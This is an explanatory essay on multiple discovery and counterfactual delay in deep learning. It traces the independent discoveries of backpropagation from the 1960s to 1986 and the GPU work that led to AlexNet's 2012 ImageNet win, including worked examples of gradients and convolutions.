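# Multiple discovery in deep learning and whether its breakthroughs would have come anyway

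## What multiple discovery and counterfactual delay mean

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people independently discover the same thing. For example, in 1971 Stephen Cook, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proved a theorem about satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. He showed that a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. Leonid Levin, in Moscow, proved something roughly equivalent at about the same time. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) lists this pair with dozens of others, many of them also made by people on two different continents.

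Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on data. Researchers working independently reached several of its central ideas more than once, sometimes within weeks of each other and sometimes decades apart. That makes it a good field in which to ask how much any one discoverer mattered. If a given researcher had gone into another line of work, or a given paper had never appeared, how much later would someone else have reached the same result?

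Much of the vocabulary for this question comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton. A *multiple* is a discovery that two or more people or teams make independently, at about the same time or years apart. A *singleton* is a discovery that, as far as anyone knows, only one person or team ever made. A *rediscovery* is a multiple in which the later finder did not know of a much earlier one. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton compared the earlier finding to a signal that got lost in the noise and had to be sent again. Johannes Kepler classified the semiregular tilings of the plane (patterns of two or more kinds of regular polygon that look the same at every corner) in 1619. Whitty counts at least three rediscoveries of this classification, one of them by an Italian entomologist in 1907.

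### From "found twice" to "bound to be found"

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The cases came from histories of science and technology and include calculus, oxygen, the telephone and natural selection. Ogburn explained them mainly by the existing stock of knowledge and tools. Once people have the boat and the steam engine, somebody will very probably combine them, but no amount of need for faster transport will produce a steamboat before the steam engine exists. The steam engine is the *limiting input*, the resource whose absence stops people from making a discovery or stops the discovery from working. In deep learning, the limiting input might be computing power, data, software or an earlier idea.

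Merton took up the argument in 1961 with 264 cases, which *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) dates to 1600–1950. He went further than Ogburn and proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", with singletons as the residual cases that need a special explanation (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on his work). On this view, a singleton has only one finder because the others stopped when they heard the news. He argued that scientists worry so much about priority because they believe that somebody is close behind them, which Brooke, writing in the London Review of Books, counts among Merton's more plausible arguments. Ogburn had similarly thought that a list of inventions made only once would prove little, since nobody has reason to invent something that everybody already knows.

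The argument from multiple discovery starts with two people who made the same discovery independently. If either had been missing, the other would still have made it, so neither was necessary. The cause must therefore lie in what they shared, which is the knowledge and tools of their day and their field's attention to the problem. Multiples are common, so most discoveries are probably of this kind. The conclusion that neither person was necessary is hard to fault, because the other did make the discovery. The claims about shared causes and about most discoveries need more evidence than a list of multiples can supply.

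Two people can make discoveries independently of each other and still depend on the same source. In 2013 Yitang Zhang and James Maynard made independent advances on the gaps between prime numbers. Whitty traces both to a 2005 breakthrough by Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım, which ended a stalemate of almost twenty years. Maynard's advance would still have come without Zhang, but without the 2005 result both advances might have been delayed for a good while. The common source can also be unpublished. The physicist James Peebles, in *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024), points out that half-formed ideas travel through a field as gossip, in casual remarks whose importance nobody sees until they reach someone ready to act on them, so people who honestly report that they worked alone may have heard the same rumor.

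Failed searches are a harder problem, because they leave no record. Merton recognized that historians know who made a discovery but usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Suppose that each searcher has a 1 percent chance of success. With 200 searchers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. With 20 searchers, it is about 18 percent. Merton therefore warned that funders who cut "wasteful duplication" might prevent an otherwise inevitable discovery or delay it for years. Clancy argues more generally in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of multiples prove that multiples are possible but can't show how common they are, because nobody drew the lists from a survey of all ideas.

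An idea can have little effect if it arrives before people can use it. Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved an important theorem about groups of permutations in 1979, but most of it was already in a book that Camille Jordan had published in 1870. Whitty reports the mathematician Peter Cameron's guess that nobody thought the theorem worth pursuing because it had little use until mathematicians had the classification of the finite simple groups to apply it to. Jordan's 109-year lead made almost no difference to the subject. Merton argued that duplicate discoveries are less superfluous than they look, because a finding that several people announce has a better chance of reaching those who can use it.

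Finally, counting multiple discoveries requires deciding when two discoveries are the same. Ogburn and Thomas credited the conservation of energy to five people. The historian Thomas Kuhn, whom Whitty quotes, denied that it was a simultaneous discovery. He thought several people had produced different pieces, which were only later put together into the theory. Judging sameness too loosely leads to what Merton called *adumbrationism*, the habit of reading a later discovery back into vague earlier anticipations of it. For example, the Roman poet Lucretius wrote that the young Earth produced all sorts of monsters, which died out because they could not feed themselves or breed. A reader who already knows Darwin will find natural selection in those lines, but Lucretius did not explain how small inherited differences could add up to a new species, and nobody could have worked out an explanation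 from the poem. A fair test is whether a competent reader with only the earlier text could have done what the later work does. For a machine learning method, that usually means whether the reader could have programmed it.

### Three dates and the length of a delay

A discovery that would have come anyway might still have come years later. *Counterfactual delay* is how many years later a result would have arrived, and how many years later the field would have adopted it, if a given person or paper had not existed. A result can arrive long before the field adopts it, so it helps to separate three dates. The *idea date* is when somebody first writes a method down, the *demonstration date* is when somebody first shows convincingly that it works, and the *adoption date* is when the field adopts it.

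In an invented example, Ana describes a new method in 1990 in a technical report that hardly anyone reads. In 2006 Ben, a student in another country who has never seen the report, writes up the same method in his notes. In January 2010 Ben's laboratory publishes a paper in which the method outperforms every other method on a standard test, and by January 2012 most of the field uses it. The idea date is 1990, the demonstration date is 2010 and the adoption date is 2012. Meanwhile, Carla's laboratory is working toward the same result with free software that Ben's laboratory wrote, and would reach it in January 2011 if nobody else did so first.

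| What is missing | Delay to the idea | Delay to the demonstration | Delay to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 years | none | none |
| The 2010 paper | none | 6 months | 6 months |
| Ben | none | 1 year | 1 year |
| Ben's whole laboratory | none | 3 years | 3 years |

If only the paper is missing, Ben and his colleagues still know how to get the result, and they put it in their next paper in July 2010. If Ben is missing, Carla gets there in January 2011. If the whole laboratory is missing, Carla has to write the software first and needs until January 2013. (The last column assumes that the field takes two years to come round whoever does the convincing, which is optimistic if Carla is less well known.)

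Six months, one year and three years are all correct estimates of how much the breakthrough of 2010 sped things up, because each imagines removing something different from history. People who disagree about whether an advance was inevitable may likewise have different removals in mind. Removing more can cause a longer delay. Clancy recounts that when the First World War and then the Cold War cut whole research communities off from each other, their work diverged, and some problems solved on one side stayed open on the other for decades.

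Removing one person from history removes all of that person's work, so the total delay may be large even if the delay to each result is short. Merton held that a scientific genius is equivalent to a considerable number of lesser scientists, because others would eventually make each of the genius's discoveries, but it would take many people to make them all. For example, Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, left many findings unpublished that other people later rediscovered.

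### The case for singletons

In 2024 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth asked readers of the forum LessWrong for examples of discoveries that nobody else was anywhere close to making. Wentworth granted that the history of science is full of the multiples that interested Merton, but argued that researchers who want to make a difference should study the opposite. Wentworth knew of no list of such discoveries, and readers sent in dozens of candidates.

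Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity, which he worked out from pea plants in 1865, look like a strong example of a singleton. Nobody matched the work until 1900, when Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak did. According to one reply, a long period of neglect like this is close to the only thing that can verify a singleton, because it shows that no rival was about to publish. But the neglect also means that Mendel's work changed little before the others reached the same results anyway. Removing Mendel delays the idea date by 35 years but barely changes the adoption date.

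Special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory about space and time for observers in steady motion, was already within others' reach. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had much of the mathematics, and Einstein himself later described the theory as ripe for discovery. General relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, is a better candidate for a discovery that would have been long delayed without him. David Hilbert was closing in on the final equations in 1915 at almost the same time as Einstein, but he was building on Einstein's unfinished work, as one of the replies pointed out. Without Einstein, Hilbert would not have reached his version then either, and nobody knows how much longer the theory would have taken.

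A follower of Merton can always say that others would have made Einstein's discovery if he had not made it first. The same can be said of any singleton, which is a reason to be wary of the argument, and Merton himself, quoted by Whitty, called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". It is more useful to ask how many people were in a position to make the discovery. Whitty describes a conjecture about coloring the edges of graphs that Fiorini and Wilson made in 1977, at the same time as S. Fisk. Many people were studying such colorings, so the coincidence is not surprising. The proof came only in 1998, in Tom Fowler's doctoral dissertation, and relied on advanced mathematical methods that a small, well-coordinated group knew how to use. Whitty thinks a simultaneous proof was very unlikely. Clancy suspects that the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance is clear only in hindsight,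 since few people look for them.

But a discovery can be worth making early even if it isn't a singleton. An example from another of the replies is an imagined science in which the important discoveries have to come in a fixed order, one a year. Making one of them a year early brings all the later ones forward by a year as well.

### Some terms from machine learning

Recent discoveries in machine learning are easy to date because researchers post *preprints*, papers put online before a journal or conference has reviewed them. The exact posting date is public and gives the latest possible idea date, although the researchers may have had the idea long before. A *benchmark* is a standard test with fixed data and scoring, used to compare rival methods. A large improvement on a well-known benchmark is often what convinces a field, so benchmark results help to establish demonstration dates.

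A *neural network* is a program that turns numbers into other numbers, for instance the pixels of a photograph into a guess at what is in it. It consists of many units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The units are arranged in *layers*, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs. A layer computes y = f(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights, b the list of constants, f the simple function and y the list of outputs. A network with many layers is called deep, which is where the name "deep learning" comes from.

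A *recurrent network* processes a sequence, such as a sentence, one item at a time. At each step, it combines the new item with its internal state from the previous step, so the state serves as a kind of running summary.

Nearly all of this consists of enormous numbers of multiplications and additions. A *GPU*, or graphics processing unit, is a chip originally designed to draw images for video games. It can do thousands of these calculations at once, far more than an ordinary processor can.

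The weights come from training. The network starts with random weights and makes guesses on examples with known answers, and a formula called the loss, L, turns its errors into a single number. *Training by gradient* means working out, for every weight w, how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. This slope is ∂L/∂w, and the gradient is the list of all the slopes. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. This process repeats, often many thousands of times. Finding the slopes by changing one weight at a time would take a separate run of the network for each weight, which is impractical when there are millions of them. Several people found backpropagation, a method that computes all the slopes with roughly as much computation as a few runs.

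## Backpropagation, 1960 to 1986

Backpropagation computes all the slopes by running the network forward once and then going back over the same calculations in reverse order. In an example with three weights, the inputs x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 feed one *hidden unit*, a unit between the inputs and the output, through the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. The hidden unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The network then multiplies the hidden unit's output, h, by the third weight, w₃ = 2, to get its answer, y = w₃h. The right answer is 5, and the loss is half the squared error, L = ½(y − 5)².

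In the forward pass, h = 1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 4, so y = 2 × 4 = 8 and L = ½ × 3² = 4.5. The backward pass starts at the loss:

1. A slight rise in y raises the loss y − 5 = 3 times as much, so ∂L/∂y = 3.
2. Since y = w₃h, the slope for w₃ is 3 × h = 12, and the slope for h is 3 × w₃ = 6.
3. Since h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the slope for w₁ is 6 × x₁ = 18, and the slope for w₂ is 6 × x₂ = 6.

Raising w₁ from 1 to 1.01 increases the loss from 4.5 to about 4.68. That is a rise of 0.18 for a change of 0.01, which confirms the derivative of 18. One training step with η = 0.01 moves the weights to 0.82, 0.94 and 1.88, and the loss drops to about 0.97.

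The saving comes from the slope for h. Step 3 uses it twice, and with a thousand inputs it would serve for a thousand weights. In a deeper network, each layer's slopes come from the slopes of the layer above it. If unit j feeds several units k, its slope is a sum over all of them:

∂L/∂hⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ f′(sₖ) ∂L/∂hₖ

Here wⱼₖ is the weight from j to k, sₖ is the sum inside unit k, and f′(sₖ) is the slope of that unit's simple function. (In the example this slope is 1, because the sum is positive.)

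Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz had in 1676, but the rule doesn't specify the order of the calculations. Writing out the slope for each weight separately means adding up a product for every route from that weight to the loss, and the work typically grows exponentially with the network's depth. Crediting Leibniz with backpropagation would therefore be adumbrationism, or reading a later discovery into earlier work.

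In the backward order, computing the gradient takes about three times as much work as the forward pass alone, however many weights there are. This is because multiplying a weight by an input takes one multiplication on the way forward and two on the way back, one for the slope of the weight and one for the slope of the input. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, gives the same ratio for any calculation made of additions and multiplications. The *reverse mode* is the general method, and backpropagation is the special case for neural networks. For calculations of all kinds, Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, put the factor below six and typically at two or three. The drawback is memory, since the computer has to keep h and every other intermediate value from the forward pass for use in the backward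 pass.

### Who found it, and what for

The first people to find backpropagation, Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961, were working on optimal control, the mathematics of choosing, say, a rocket's thrust at every moment so that it ends up in the right place. The rocket's state at each moment depends on its state a moment before, much as each layer of a network depends on the previous layer. To learn how a small change in thrust at any moment would affect how far the rocket ends up from its target, the engineer works backward from the end. In 1962 Stuart Dreyfus derived the method using only the chain rule.

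The control theorists' procedure closely matches the one used in neural networks. Dreyfus (1990), in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure*, joined all the training examples into one large network and got a standard control problem. But Jürgen Schmidhuber, a Swiss-based AI researcher who has written at length on who deserves credit for deep learning, explains in *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014) that the control theorists used full matrices to pass derivatives from each stage to the one before it. They did not discuss links that skip a stage, or the computation a program can save when most connections are missing. He allows that these refinements may have seemed obvious to them.

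Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, was working on a different problem. A computer rounds each intermediate result slightly, and he wanted to know how far off the final answer could be. Each rounding error affects the answer in proportion to the slope of the answer with respect to that intermediate result. So Linnainmaa needed the slopes of one number with respect to thousands of others, which is also what training a network requires. He told Griewank that the solution came to him in a Copenhagen park in 1970. His master's thesis of that year, which included program code, covered calculations of any structure. But it was in Finnish, he published nothing from it in English until 1976, and he did not present the method as an efficient way to compute gradients.

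Others came to the method from more distant fields. G. M. Ostrovskii had used it for models of chemical processes about five years before Linnainmaa, by Griewank's dating, and published it with colleagues in 1971. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, reached it around 1971 while trying to turn Freud's theory of psychic energy into mathematics. Bernt Speelpenning reached it in 1980 after Bill Gear asked him to generate efficient derivative code automatically, and Baydin and colleagues credit him with the first program that fully automated the method.

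The method became a lasting part of neural network research in the 1980s. The psychologist David Rumelhart worked it out in San Diego in 1982, David Parker did so at about the same time, and Yann LeCun published a version in France in 1985. The oddest rediscovery was Griewank's, in the summer of 1987. He had just arrived at Argonne National Laboratory, where a colleague challenged him to name a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much computation as the function itself. In taking up the challenge, he rediscovered the reverse mode, which was at least 17 years old and already famous in another field.

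Not all of these discoveries were independent. Kelley, Bryson and Dreyfus all worked in control theory, so they count as one. Werbos is at best a partly independent case. He had studied control theory, and Yu-Chi Ho, who wrote a standard textbook on it with Bryson, sat on a committee that judged his work. Werbos later wrote that he could have derived his method by extending control theory but had found it easier to prove directly. Hardly anyone in the 1980s could have learned the method from Linnainmaa's thesis, which was in Finnish.

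Werbos also suspected that his idea had reached Rumelhart's circle by word of mouth, though he stressed that he was not accusing anyone of plagiarism. He remembered a stranger at a party in Cambridge, Massachusetts, describing a way to get all the derivatives in a single pass. Rumelhart firmly denied having heard of Werbos before publication. Peebles describes ideas spreading through gossip in physics, so such a leak is possible, but Rumelhart's route to the method counts against it. He started from a rule for training single-layer networks, pretended that every unit was linear, and realized only afterward that he was doing gradient descent. His group learned of Parker's work after making its own discovery, and Parker drew attention to Werbos. Even a strict count includes at least half a dozen independent discoverers.

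### The 1986 paper and the argument over credit

In October 1986, *Nature* published the four-page article that made backpropagation famous, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986). It described the algorithm and reported what the hidden units had learned. Geoffrey Hinton was then at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Ronald Williams worked with Rumelhart in San Diego.

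In their first task, the network had to recognize whether a row of six zeros and ones reads the same in both directions. No single input gives any evidence of symmetry, so the network has to combine inputs in its hidden units. It learned to do this with only two hidden units, after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows. In each hidden unit, the weights on either side of the middle had equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetrical row canceled to zero. The weights on each side had sizes in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, which gives every pattern on one side a different total, so only its mirror image can cancel it.

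In the second, more striking task, the network received facts about two families, one English and one Italian, with family trees of the same shape. Each fact had the form "Colin has aunt X", and the network had to supply X. Every person had a separate input unit, so the inputs did not show who was Italian or who was whose grandparent. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 facts, one hidden unit mostly distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. The network also got the remaining four facts right. Four facts are a tiny test, but the easily interpreted hidden units showed that a network could form useful concepts that nobody had given it.

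Rumelhart and colleagues also addressed the standard objection to gradient descent, that it can get stuck in a *local minimum*. This is a setting of the weights from which every small step increases the error, although much better settings exist elsewhere. Based on many runs rather than a proof, they reported that this very rarely mattered and that adding a few more connections usually let gradient descent get around the problem.

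The 1986 paper lists four references and credits Parker and LeCun with independently discovering variants, but it mentions neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos. This omission is central to Schmidhuber's complaint. In his view, Linnainmaa invented the method, Kelley had a precursor, and Werbos proposed it for neural networks, while the 1986 team experimentally analyzed a known method. In *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks*, Schmidhuber (2022) objects that several of those who republished the method in the 1980s failed to cite the earlier work even in later surveys.

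Hinton agrees with some of this. In 2020, after Schmidhuber criticized the decision to award Hinton the Honda Prize, Hinton replied on Reddit, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation" (quoted in Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?*). He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that the team had failed to cite its predecessors because it did not know of them. He does claim to have clearly demonstrated that backpropagation can learn interesting internal representations, which he says made it popular. Wadhwa (2024), in *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize misses the point*, recounts how the dispute resumed when Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

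The two men's accounts are largely compatible on the question of delay, because Schmidhuber is mostly talking about when the idea appeared and Hinton about when it was demonstrated. They do clash over Shun'ichi Amari, a Japanese mathematician. Schmidhuber's *Annotated history* credits Amari with training multilayer networks by gradient descent in 1967 and obtaining useful internal representations about two decades before Rumelhart's team, though by a generally less efficient method. If that is right, the 1986 demonstration was not the first, but it was still the first to convince many people. Rumelhart was happy to believe that Amari had the idea but thought Amari had not done anything with it.

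### Why the people who needed it missed it

The researchers who most needed backpropagation spent years looking for it in the 1960s and failed, so it was harder to find than the number of people who discovered it suggests. There is a record of their failed searches, though Merton worried that such searches leave none.

Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who invented the perceptron, an early neural network, wrote of "back-propagating" errors in a 1962 book, but his method was a set of rules of thumb for guessing which hidden units had caused a mistake. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained single units by gradient descent and then tried for years to train two layers at once. Widrow later said they would have given their eye teeth for something like backpropagation.

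Bad luck may be part of the answer, since few people ever worked on the problem. A more specific explanation is the kind of unit they used. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had modeled the neuron in 1943 as a device that is either on or off, and most early networks used the same design. The output of such a unit jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so the factor f′ in the formula above turns every slope in the lower layers into zero. Widrow gave this as the reason. Werbos remembered telling Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, in the early 1970s that smooth units would solve the problem. By Werbos's account, Minsky replied that everybody knew a neuron was a 0-or-1 device and that nobody would believe the two of them if they denied it.

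This explanation is convincing up to a point, but smooth units were already known. Rosenblatt's own book discusses perceptrons that have them, and Widrow and Hoff computed their errors from the smooth sum inside the unit, before the threshold. Researchers thought of neurons as on-or-off out of habit, which helps to explain why outsiders did better. Rockets, chemical reactors and rounding errors involve smooth quantities from the start, so engineers who wanted derivatives didn't have to overcome that habit. The long list of people who found the method is therefore good evidence that the mathematics was easy to discover, but much weaker evidence that its use in neural networks was.

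Distrust of gradient descent may also have delayed backpropagation, though it better explains why people who heard of the method dismissed it than why nobody thought of it. When Minsky was asked about Werbos's idea years later, he called it trivial and impractical, because it learned slowly and such methods usually got stuck. Hinton raised the same objection when Rumelhart told him about backpropagation in 1982. He spent the next couple of years mainly on Boltzmann machines, a rival kind of network. When these proved very slow, he went back to backpropagation, and since none of the students in his group wanted to program it, he did it himself over a weekend. Only experiments could settle whether networks got stuck, and people who expected failure had little reason to run them.

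Minsky thought computers were too slow before the 1980s, but computing power was not the limiting input for demonstrations as small as those of 1986. The family-tree network had 576 weights, not counting the constants. Going through 100 facts 1,500 times means 150,000 forward and backward passes, or about 260 million multiplications. Helsinki researchers took their heavy computing jobs to an IBM 7094 in Copenhagen. A machine of that class could do roughly 100,000 multiplications a second, so the whole run would have taken about three quarters of an hour, or perhaps a few hours with the overheads. Minsky's coauthor Seymour Papert likewise said that the demonstrations could easily have been done in 1970, though he meant it as a criticism of how small they were. Schmidhuber's *Annotated history* points out that computing was about 1,000 times cheaper in 1985 than in 1970. That mattered because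 a researcher who does not yet know what will work needs many runs, most of which fail.

Some explanations are harder to test. Early researchers may have thought of networks as machines for logic, which would make smooth functions seem irrelevant, or they may have wanted to distance themselves from control theory. But knowing control theory didn't guarantee that someone would see the connection. By Werbos's account, Ho doubted the new method would work and wanted theorems first.

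The rest of Werbos's story, mostly from his own recollections, shows how little the date of an idea can mean. In 1972 he wrote a 20-page paper on training a multilayer network. His committee agreed that the method would work but thought it too simple for a Harvard doctorate. He got the degree in 1974 by applying it to political forecasting, with only a short discussion of neural networks. The next year he lent the thesis to Laveen Kanal, an expert on pattern recognition, and it got buried on Kanal's desk. Kanal later wondered whether mentioning neural networks in the title, *Beyond Regression*, would have helped. A 1978 article announced the method but, because of page limits, omitted the appendix that explained it. Werbos finally presented the method for neural networks at a conference in 1981.

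### How long the delays would have been

No single person made much difference to the mathematics of backpropagation. Without Kelley, the field would still have had Bryson's version a year later, and without Linnainmaa, it would still have had the closely related work that Ostrovskii and his colleagues published in 1971. People kept rediscovering the method every few years until 1987, and several of them didn't know of any earlier work.

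Backpropagation's use in neural networks depended on fewer people. Leaving aside Amari's different method, Werbos was about a decade ahead of Rumelhart and Parker. Without him, the idea would have come in 1982 instead of about 1971, but little else would have changed because, as with Mendel, so few people built on his work in between. If Rumelhart had been missing, Parker would still have had the method at about the same time, and LeCun would still have published it by 1985.

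Adoption is the hardest to judge. It was fast after 1986, and Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT estimated that the neural-network research community grew from 200 people to 1,200 by 1988. The *Nature* article was one cause, but the same three men also had a longer chapter on the method in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a widely read book published the same year, so the absence of the article alone would have delayed adoption by months at most. Without Rumelhart, the delay would have been longer, since Parker and LeCun had nothing as persuasive as the family trees. But Hinton and his collaborator Terrence Sejnowski badly wanted a way to train hidden units and were finding Boltzmann machines too slow, so they would probably have picked up Parker's or LeCun's version within a few years. Without the whole group around Rumelhart and Hinton, somebody else would have had to run the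 experiments and persuade other researchers.

| What is missing | Delay to the mathematics | Delay to its use in neural networks | Delay to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linnainmaa | 1 year at most | none | none |
| Werbos | none | about 10 years | little or none |
| The 1986 *Nature* article | none | none | a few months at most |
| Rumelhart | none | 0 to 3 years | 1 to 3 years |
| The whole group around Rumelhart and Hinton | none | 0 to 3 years | 3 to 5 years |

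The figures in the last column are guesses, and the bottom one is the least certain because it depends on how soon another group would have seriously tried the method.

The field could also have adopted backpropagation sooner. A sympathetic sponsor with some computer time might have saved much of the roughly 15 years between Werbos's idea and its adoption. That would not have brought today's deep learning forward by 15 years. By Schmidhuber's count, researchers took four decades after Linnainmaa's thesis to widely accept plain backpropagation for networks with many layers. In such networks the gradients tend to shrink toward zero as they pass back through the layers, and training them on tasks that mattered required far faster hardware than anyone had in 1986.

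## The 2012 image-recognition breakthrough on GPUs

By 2012 anyone could buy a video-game graphics card that fast. That October AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won an annual image-recognition contest with roughly 60 percent as many errors as the runner-up. Within about a year, most of the contest's entrants were using the same kind of network. AlexNet is named after Alex Krizhevsky, the graduate student who programmed it. He worked with another student, Ilya Sutskever, and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton.

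The basic design was decades old by 2012. Schmidhuber (2021), in *2011: DanNet triggers deep CNN revolution*, traces it to Kunihiko Fukushima in 1979 and its combination with backpropagation to Alex Waibel in 1987. Yann LeCun's team used it to read handwritten zip codes in 1989. At one point LeCun's networks read more than 10 percent of checks deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. The remaining questions are why a convincing demonstration on ordinary photographs took until 2012 and how much longer it would have taken without the Toronto team.

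### What a convolutional network does

A *convolutional network* checks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. For example, a row of seven pixels that is dark on the left and bright on the right might have the values 0 0 0 9 9 9 9. A unit with two weights, −1 and 1, subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbor. Sliding the unit along the row gives 0 0 9 0 0 0, where the 9 marks the change from dark to bright. The sliding operation is a convolution, and the set of weights is a *kernel*.

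Most such networks then apply *max-pooling*, which keeps only the largest number in each small group. In groups of two, the six numbers above become 0 9 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the convolution gives 0 0 0 9 0 0, but pooling still gives 0 9 0, so the later layers receive the same input despite the shift. Real kernels are two-dimensional, and training sets their weights. Later layers apply more kernels to the results of earlier ones, which lets them respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

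Reusing a kernel at every position greatly reduces the number of weights a layer needs. AlexNet's first layer has 96 kernels, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colors, for a total of about 35,000 weights. If each of the layer's 290,400 outputs had its own connection to each of the 150,528 numbers in the input image, the layer would need about 44 billion weights.

The saving in arithmetic is much smaller. Each of the 290,400 outputs still takes 363 multiplications, so this one layer takes about 105 million for each image. But no output depends on any other in the same layer, so a GPU can compute hundreds of them at the same time.

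It is hard to keep all those processors supplied with numbers. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, timed the multiplication of two 1,000 × 1,000 tables on a graphics card at about 20 milliseconds. The arithmetic took half a percent of that time, and moving numbers to and from the card took the rest. Convolutions suit a GPU because it can load a few weights once and use them at thousands of positions. But the programmer has to keep the whole network in the card's own memory, which limits the network's size.

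### AlexNet and its two error rates

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017; a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes a network with eight layers of weights. Five are convolutional, and in the other three every unit connects to every unit of the layer below. The network has about 60 million weights and 650,000 units. It takes a color image of 224 × 224 pixels and outputs a probability for each of 1,000 categories, such as leopard and grille.

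The network was too large for one card with 3 gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky split it across two Nvidia GTX 580s, which are consumer gaming cards. Each card held half of the kernels, and the two exchanged data only at certain layers. The computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history by a curator at the Computer History Museum. Training went through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times and took five to six days.

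The team thought its most important choice was the simple function inside each unit. Most earlier networks used a smooth S-shaped curve, which slows training because it is nearly flat at both ends. AlexNet's units replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. In a test, a smaller network reached the same training error six times faster with this function than with an S-shaped curve. The team also used *dropout*, which sets a random half of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step so that no unit can depend on particular other units. Without dropout, the network showed substantial *overfitting*, meaning it did far better on the training images than on new ones.

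In the contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a program named five categories for each test photograph and made an error only if the right one was not among them. Accounts of AlexNet give its error rate as either 15.3 or 16.4 percent, and both figures are correct because the team submitted more than one entry. The official results from ImageNet (2012) list 16.4 percent for an entry trained only on the images the contest supplied, and 15.3 percent for one that used extra images.

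The 16.4 percent entry averaged the predictions of five networks. To get 15.3 percent, the team added two more networks, which it had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of about 15 million images in 22,000 categories. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, scored 26.2 percent and reported using no extra images, so 16.4 percent is the fairer comparison. A single AlexNet had an error rate of 18.2 percent and would still have won by eight points.

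### The near misses

People had been running neural networks on graphics cards for years before 2012, but the early gains were small. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2006), in *Using GPUs for machine learning algorithms*, made a small two-layer network a little over three times faster. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, then sped up convolutional networks by 3.1 to 4.1 times with a GPU, but they also got 2.4 to 3.0 times by writing better code for an ordinary processor. The graphics card was only about a third faster than the better code, too small a gain to justify buying one.

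Software was part of the trouble. Until 2007, programmers could use a GPU only by expressing their problem as drawing operations, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). Nvidia then released CUDA, which let them write ordinary programs for its cards, and the speedups grew quickly. Raina and colleagues, at Stanford, trained their networks up to 70 times faster than on a two-core processor. A network with 100 million weights, more than AlexNet would have, took about a day to train instead of several weeks. But the network was not convolutional, and it learned from unlabeled images, so it would have needed further training to name what was in a photograph.

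A group in Bonn came closer in December 2009. Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, made convolutional networks 95 to 115 times faster on a single card. One of their largest networks took 34 milliseconds per training image, at 512 × 512 pixels. At that rate, 90 passes through 1.2 million images would have taken about six weeks. They had two desktop machines with eight GPUs each, and either one could have cut this to less than a week if the work divided evenly. They said they next planned to train on high-resolution natural images using several GPUs. But their network had far fewer kernels than AlexNet, and its 8.6 percent error on NORB, a standard set of pictures of small objects, was unremarkable.

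IDSIA, the Swiss laboratory where Schmidhuber worked, came closest to the same breakthrough. Dan Cireşan, a postdoctoral researcher there, wrote fast GPU code for deep convolutional networks, which Cireşan, Meier and colleagues described in a January 2011 technical report, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*. Schmidhuber calls the network DanNet. The conference version, *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, reports a speedup of 10 to 60 times, with the largest gains for the largest networks. Two of the group's four cards were GTX 580s, the model Krizhevsky used.

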